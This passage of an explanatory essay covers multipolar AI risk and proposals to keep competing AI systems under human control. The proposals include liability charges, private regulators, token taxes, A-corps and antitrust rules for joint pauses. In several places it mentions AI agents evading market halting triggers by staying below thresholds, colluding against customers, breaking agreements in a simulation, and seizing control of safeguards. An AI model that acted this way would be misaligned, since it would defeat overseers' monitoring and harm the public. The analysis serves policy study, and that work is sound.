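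If Chan is right, the US government resembles Anthropic in making its restraint depend on its lead. Measures that increase the lead, such as the limits on China's access to advanced chips that the US Commerce Department tightened on 16 November, might therefore encourage restraint, but they could make the race more dangerous if they also raise enmity. In the race model, the leader's safety level is its advantage divided by enmity. If the leader has an advantage of 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If chip controls raise its advantage to 0.6 but also raise enmity to 1, its safety level falls to 0.6 and the chance of disaster doubles to 40%. These numbers are invented, and the model reduces a complicated relationship to two quantities.

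The dispute over chips also provides evidence on the third link, that the system comes to work without people. AI companies still depend on physical supplies that governments can withhold, so the industry is a long way from the self-sufficient network in Critch's story. The new American limits cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to end in late November.

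But using this kind of leverage can weaken it. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy legally as it tried to build its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If China catches up, the United States will have lost a means of restraining Chinese AI companies after using it to try to win the race rather than slow it.

Shulman was right that governments would notice and talk, and they did so before any catastrophe. But he also assumed they would know the danger was fatal. In 2026 they were dealing with hacked websites and a disputed future risk, and they chose measures that required little sacrifice. Their response is therefore only weak evidence of what they would do if their own advisers warned them that everyone was going to die.

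### What experts expected

In 2021 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely various scenarios were to have been responsible. The scenarios included a single superintelligence, both halves of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, war and deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed considerably, and no scenario stood out as the most likely. Because the question assumed a catastrophe, the answers compare the scenarios without estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

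A much larger study followed in late 2025. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Saeri and colleagues received funding from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the design but did not influence the results.

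The study defines competitive dynamics as an AI race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts gave this risk an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated risks. They rated only the risks they said they had expertise in. The table compares the estimated chances of catastrophe for four of the five most severe risks.

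| Risk | Participants claiming expertise | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

The 95% confidence interval for competitive dynamics is 12.0% to 21.6%, so its place below the other three is uncertain. Its fall from 16.6% to 7% is the largest proportional drop in the table, which suggests that the experts thought ordinary policy could restrain races.

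The experts had to assume that companies and governments would take the precautions, but competition is one of the main reasons they might not. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about responsibility, which the experts assigned mostly to AI developers and governments. Competition tempts developers to lobby for weaker rules, so both may weaken at the same time, when each should be making up for the other's failures. The study also deliberately left the precautions vague, so different experts may have imagined very different policies.

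Of the study's categories, multi-agent risks are closest to the interactions that the argument for multipolar failure depends on. The study defines them as risks from the incentives and structure of systems of many agents, such as conflict, collusion, cascading failures and selection pressures. They were not among the five most severe risks. In all, 109 participants claimed expertise in them, many more than for competitive dynamics. The experts gave every risk on the list, including these, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions. A separate category, loss of human agency, covers people who delegate key decisions to AI. Multipolar failure therefore falls partly under multi-agent risks, competitive dynamics and loss of human agency, so adding their percentages would count some disasters more than once.

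The study's definition of "catastrophic" includes more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. A computer worm that shut down payments across several countries for a week could qualify, though the world would recover from it. Permanent loss of control would also qualify but is far rarer, so the 16.6% is not an estimate of its probability.

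Forecasting tournaments give a rough idea of how much the threshold matters. Those cited by Saeri and colleagues asked about far larger disasters, with 800 million deaths in one case, and produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% for 2030. Part of the difference comes from who answered. Specialists tend to give extreme events much higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. When all participants chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices, which suggests that specialists in it may take it more seriously than other experts do.

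The participants answered between September and November 2025, before Anthropic changed its policy and before the pauses and agreements of 2026. Their estimates also stop in 2030, when Critch expects most of the gradual route to extinction to begin.

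## Proposals for keeping competing systems under human control

The 2025 Delphi study left its precautions vague, but researchers have proposed many specific ones. Some would change the AI agents, and others would change the pressure on the firms that use them. These are the two kinds of intervention Critch described. Most of the proposals share the weakness that a costly safeguard gives an advantage to anyone who can avoid it.

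### A charge that binds only some firms

The fewer violations inspectors catch, the larger the charge needed to deter firms from dropping human review. In the example of a hundred firms, dropping review earns a firm $3 million a year and costs every firm, including itself, $50,000. If inspectors catch every firm that drops review, a charge above $2.95 million makes keeping it the better choice. If they catch only half, the charge must exceed $5.9 million, and if they catch a tenth, it must exceed $29.5 million.

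If the charge binds all 100 firms, they all keep their reviewers and end at 0 instead of −2. If it binds only 60, because the other 40 are in countries that don't impose it, those 40 drop review. The table shows the results in millions of dollars a year.

| Firms bound by the charge | Result for a bound firm | Result for an unbound firm | Sum over all 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −2 | −200 |
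| 30 | −3.5 | −0.5 | −140 |
| 60 | −2 | 1 | −80 |
| 80 | −1 | 2 | −40 |
| 100 | 0 | – | 0 |

If the charge binds 60 of the hundred firms, it makes the hundred $120 million a year better off in total, but all of that gain goes to the 40 firms it doesn't bind. The 60 careful firms end at −2, the same as with no charge. If the charge binds fewer than 60 firms, the firms it binds end up worse off than with no charge.

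The governments that impose the charge will then face pressure to lift it. Suppose the 60 bound firms are spread evenly over six countries. If one country lifts the charge, its ten firms go from −2 to 0.5, and the 50 firms still bound fall to −2.5. The other five countries could each gain just as much by lifting theirs.

A country with a large market could reduce this pressure by charging every firm that sells there, wherever it is based. The problem is also smaller if errors mostly harm the country where they happen, because a national charge then protects the firms that pay it. The harm from errors in hospital orders might stay within one country, but the harm from errors in financial trading probably wouldn't.

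### Regulators that compete

To impose such a charge, a government has to know whether a firm's reviewers really check anything. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) suggested leaving such checks to private companies, because governments lack the money and technical staff to keep up with AI. The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license several private regulators and require every carmaker to hire one.

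The private regulators would choose their own methods. One might search data from the cars for risky behaviour, while another might develop a way to modify the cars' software. A carmaker could switch to a cheaper regulator, but a regulator that missed the government's target could lose its licence. The regulators would therefore compete on cost and convenience, but not by lowering standards. Clark and Hadfield also hoped that safety researchers would leave AI companies to found regulators, and that a government would find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than a thousand AI companies.

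The argument for multipolar failure starts from the claim that competition rewards less oversight. This proposal addresses that step because no company could save money by going without a regulator. It might also make AI systems less opaque if regulators had a commercial reason to invent better ways of monitoring them. The government has to act first by requiring companies to take part, because the market for regulation would not exist otherwise.

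Competition could undo the scheme if private regulators won customers by being lenient. Clark and Hadfield point to the credit rating agencies of the 2008 crisis. US regulators had required ratings for many investments but shielded the agencies from lawsuits over the ratings' accuracy. A 2006 law prohibited the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating the agencies' methods. Clark and Hadfield conclude that private regulators need the strict public supervision that the agencies lacked.

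That is a fair lesson, but it makes the scheme depend on outcomes that a government can measure. Officials can count car accidents much more easily than they could measure whether an economy is becoming impossible to steer. A permanent loss of control would not show up in statistics until it was too late to revoke a licence. The scheme also needs enough customers to support several regulators, so it would suit a hundred banks better than the handful of companies that develop the most advanced AI.

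*Both eyes open* (2023) analyses regulatory markets with a mathematical model. The model assumes that one government sets the incentives and can force every AI company to work with at least one regulator, so it leaves out companies abroad that the government cannot compel.

### Systems that can make agreements

Researchers could make AI systems better at reaching agreements, rather than impose rules on them from above. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) sets out this research programme and divides the necessary abilities into understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. Conditional commitments are especially useful against a race to the bottom.

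Suppose each of the hundred firms has an agent that can sign a binding contract to keep human review, and the contract takes effect only if all hundred sign. If they all sign, each firm ends at 0. A firm that refuses cancels the deal for everyone and ends at −2, so no firm can profit by staying outside. However, one stubborn owner can block the deal. The firms could prevent this by requiring only 60 signatures, but the 40 that stay outside would then gain at the expense of those that sign, as they did with the charge.

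Cooperative AI also addresses the first link, and it requires action from researchers and the companies that build agents. Its main risk is that the same abilities could help agents cooperate against the public. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists exclusion and collusion among the possible downsides. In the vending machine simulation of July 2026, an agreement to keep drink prices high failed because GPT-5.6 Sol broke its promise. Agents that could make binding commitments would have kept the agreement, and customers would have paid more. Firms have a stronger reason to pay for agents that can hold a cartel together than for agents that can preserve human review, because firms keep the cartel's profits.

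### Measuring human influence and paying for it

Kulveit and colleagues proposed in 2025 that governments and researchers track how much influence people still have. Economists could report AI's share of national output separately from those of labour and capital. Others could measure how much popular content people still create, or how complicated new laws have become, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand them.

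These measurements would address the second link by making the loss of control easier to see. They cost less than most safeguards, so competing firms have less reason to resist them. But firms could report misleading figures. For example, a company that employs one person to approve ten thousand decisions a day could report all of them as human decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work. These measures address the third link, that the system comes to work without people, and legislatures would have to adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule prevents, the more firms gain by evading it, and a country that gives up that profit may lose power to countries that don't.

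Unlike a charge, a subsidy gives firms no reason to move abroad. If a government paid 60 of the hundred firms just over $2.95 million a year each to keep their reviewers, those 60 would keep them even if the other 40 did not. But this would cost taxpayers about $177 million a year, and firms in other countries would share the benefit. A government could also end the programme at any time to save money.

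Kulveit and colleagues also propose strengthening people's ability to intervene, by making democratic decisions faster and by having AI "delegates" represent people in negotiations that move too quickly for them. A delegate could help a voter or a small shareholder keep up, but she would need to know whether it was representing her faithfully. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

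### Markets built for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mainly at Google DeepMind, propose designing the markets in which AI agents trade before those markets develop by accident. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes such markets by how easily events inside them affect the human economy. Agents might, for instance, pay one another in a separate currency that people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. A crash in the agents' market would then do less damage to the human economy. However, a completely sealed market would be useless because its agents could do nothing for anyone outside it.

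A second paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), develops rules for these markets. It mainly addresses the possibility of many agents with limited skills together becoming as capable as a general AI without anyone noticing. Most of its rules would also apply to an economy of obedient but competing agents.

Several proposals would make an agent's owner pay for harm to others. If an agent filled a shared database with text that was 95% repetition, making the database slower and less reliable for everyone, it would pay a high fee for each addition. Before taking on a task with serious consequences, an agent would deposit money that it would lose if an independent check found negligence. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that safety checks can make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. They propose safety certificates that customers would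 pay extra for, but concede that the risks of a complex task are difficult to estimate in advance.

Their halting rules are the proposal that most directly addresses the fourth link, that people can no longer stop the system:

1. Monitoring software looks for danger signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group of agents acquiring most of the computing power.
2. The market first slows down the agents involved, by raising their transaction costs or limiting how often they can use a service.
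3. If that is not enough, it pauses all non-essential activity by agents.
4. Trading resumes after overseers have identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

Stopping an agent is harder than stopping an order on an exchange because the agent may have passed parts of its task to others. The market must therefore track everything the agent started or delegated. Agents might also learn to keep their activity just below the level that triggers a halt, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest changing the triggers and keeping them secret.

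The pause's weak point is its exemption for essential activity. In an economy where agents order medicine and schedule food deliveries, much of their activity is essential, so the pause would spare the systems that people depend on most. Halting rules would work best if hospitals and food suppliers also had to practise operating without their agents, but this would cost them money every year.

Firms could also move their agents to a market with fewer interruptions. The trading pauses that US regulators introduced for individual shares in 2010 avoided this problem by covering every exchange. That experience is encouraging, but stock exchanges are much easier to halt than agent markets, and nobody has comparable authority over all the places where agents might trade. Tomašev and colleagues point out in *Virtual Agent Economies* that no single company or government controls how separate the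 agents' economy is from the human one, so designing that separation is itself a collective action problem. *Distributional AGI Safety* notes that developers have yet to fully implement many of the measures it proposes.

### A tax on AI use

Kulveit and colleagues wanted to tax AI revenue but did not design a tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose one on tokens, the words and pieces of words that AI companies bill for. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged a customer $1 would pay 10 cents. The money would go to the country where the customer used the AI, so a company could not avoid the tax by moving its data centre to a tax haven. Companies that rent out computing power would help tax authorities check token counts.

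A company could avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers and reporting nothing. The United States, which has threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, might also threaten them over this tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries such as the European Union could resist this pressure better than one country could. They leave for future research how much the tax would raise prices or discourage useful work.

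Irwin and colleagues would tax AI only when it serves a final consumer, so that the tax doesn't discourage investment. The exemption for AI used between businesses is the most important detail for multipolar failure. Two freight companies whose agents bid against each other would pay no tax on those bids, and neither would the automated companies in Critch's Production Web when they dealt with one another. The tax could help governments support people who have lost their jobs, but it would do little to slow the automation of business between firms.

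The tax might weaken people's position by making governments less dependent on their work, as Kulveit and colleagues feared. Irwin and colleagues share this concern and argue that governments should introduce the tax while they still have a reason to care about citizens.

### Knowing whom to sue

Making firms pay for the damage they cause requires knowing which firm caused it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this difficulty with a story set in 2030. A woman lets an AI agent speed up her internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because her home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use that network.

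Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate to have legal effect, so a court could trace the action to the A-corp and then to its owners. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented, and the A-corp could lose its own money. Arbel and colleagues expect these penalties to influence the AI systems too, because the systems need money and computing power to pursue their goals.

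This addresses the first link by making carelessness expensive, and the second by leaving a record. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption won't be enough and discuss legal mandates. Without a mandate, firms that expect to cause damage would have the strongest reason to stay out.

Liability works best when one firm causes a clear harm. If a hundred firms each make the economy slightly less reliable, a victim may be able to identify all of them and still be unable to prove which one caused her loss. The proposal is also risky because companies that own property and are run by AI are among the main elements of the Production Web. Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised A-corps to run out of money, leaving those that use their resources well. The survivors would be easier to sue, but competition would also favour those that needed people least. Gradual disempowerment is one of the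 objections Arbel and colleagues respond to.

### When agreeing to slow down may be illegal

In 2021, Critch suggested that antitrust law might be one reason company boards fail to agree on a slower pace. The question became practical in June 2026, when Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines whether US law would allow such an agreement.

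The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. If a court saw a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, the companies might not be allowed to argue that it made anyone safer.

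Even if a court considered their reasons, safety might not be an acceptable one. A professional association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI differently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company that relied on this argument could face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damages.

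The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on any model that fails. Other developers would then pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, but the others can continue. A formal agreement would be more effective but carry much more legal risk. Having each company sign a separate contract with the same auditor falls between the two. Felstead points out that features that make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists.

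US authorities offer little guidance on cooperation between competitors. They have withdrawn their general guidelines, and getting their opinion on a particular plan often takes months, according to Just Security. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened an inquiry into what new guidelines should cover.

Members of the U.S. Congress have proposed an exemption that would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI if they did so only to reduce certain security risks. These include AI that helps to build weapons, disrupts critical infrastructure or substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it and shut it down. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsored the Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), in July. A companion bill in the House has co-sponsors from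 both parties, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in advance and, if anyone sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and for that purpose alone. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer catch up.

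The exemption would not be limited to AI developers, so the hundred firms might try to use it for an agreement to keep human review. They would probably have trouble, because slightly worse loan decisions are not obviously a security risk of the kind the bill covers. Each firm would also be $2 million a year better off under the agreement, which could make it hard to prove that safety was the only purpose. The bill also would not require anyone to join an agreement or punish a company for breaking one.

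Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit production or technical development. A joint pause fits that description closely. The treaty allows exceptions for agreements that improve production or promote technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. To qualify, companies would have to argue that slowing a technology down can count as technical or economic progress.

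A law requiring every company to pause would largely avoid these problems, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. For the same reason, the charge is preferable to a private agreement between the hundred firms.

### The case against strong coordination

Antitrust law discourages such agreements for good reason. Companies that can agree on how fast to improve their products can also protect their profits, and rules that the largest companies helped write may hurt smaller rivals. Felstead himself opposes a general exemption from antitrust law and warns that companies could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.

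A public authority could be even more dangerous. An institution would need access to almost all business to pause every agent in an economy, and it could use that access against a political opponent's company. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the AI systems themselves, could take control of the central parts of an agent market and use its safeguards as weapons. The experts in the Delphi study thought centralised power was about as likely as competition to cause a catastrophe.

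Some people see competition between AI systems as a protection. In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that humanity would be safer with several powerful AI systems than with one, because if one tried to exterminate people, others might interfere to stop it from becoming stronger. Cowen expressed a similar hope when he predicted lasting checks and balances.

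Competing AI systems could plausibly stop any one of them from taking over by checking one another, but these checks offer much less protection against multipolar failure. Rival systems have a reason to stop an attack that would strengthen the attacker, but not a harm to which they all contribute and which gives none of them an advantage over the others. The checks also disappear if the systems find it more profitable to collude.

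The objection to concentrated power is stronger against a world government or an industry-wide body with authority over every important decision than against a narrow rule that applies to everyone. Enforcing a charge for dropping human review takes inspectors and courts, and a country can vote to abolish the charge. Dividing enforcement among several regulators also makes regulatory capture harder, although regulators that depend on the firms they inspect may then compete to be lenient.

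### Rivals that accepted binding rules

Appeals to companies' consciences have a poor record. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and no company did. The White House accord of 2026 also relied on voluntary action.

Other industries have better precedents. After a fire in 2012 and the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in 2013 killed many garment workers in Bangladesh, European clothing retailers, including H&M, created an agreement on factory safety. Clark and Hadfield report that members committed to safety standards and to funding safety programmes, and that independent arbitrators could enforce these commitments. Trade unions sat on the agreement's governing board, and a representative of the International Labour Organization chaired it. Competing retailers thus agreed to safety spending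 that outsiders could enforce.

Their situation was easier than that of the hundred firms. The disasters were visible, customers could connect them with particular brands, and inspectors could check whether a factory had a fire exit. An agreement to preserve human control over AI would have to work without a recent disaster, and inspectors would have to judge whether a reviewer who approves a decision has understood it.
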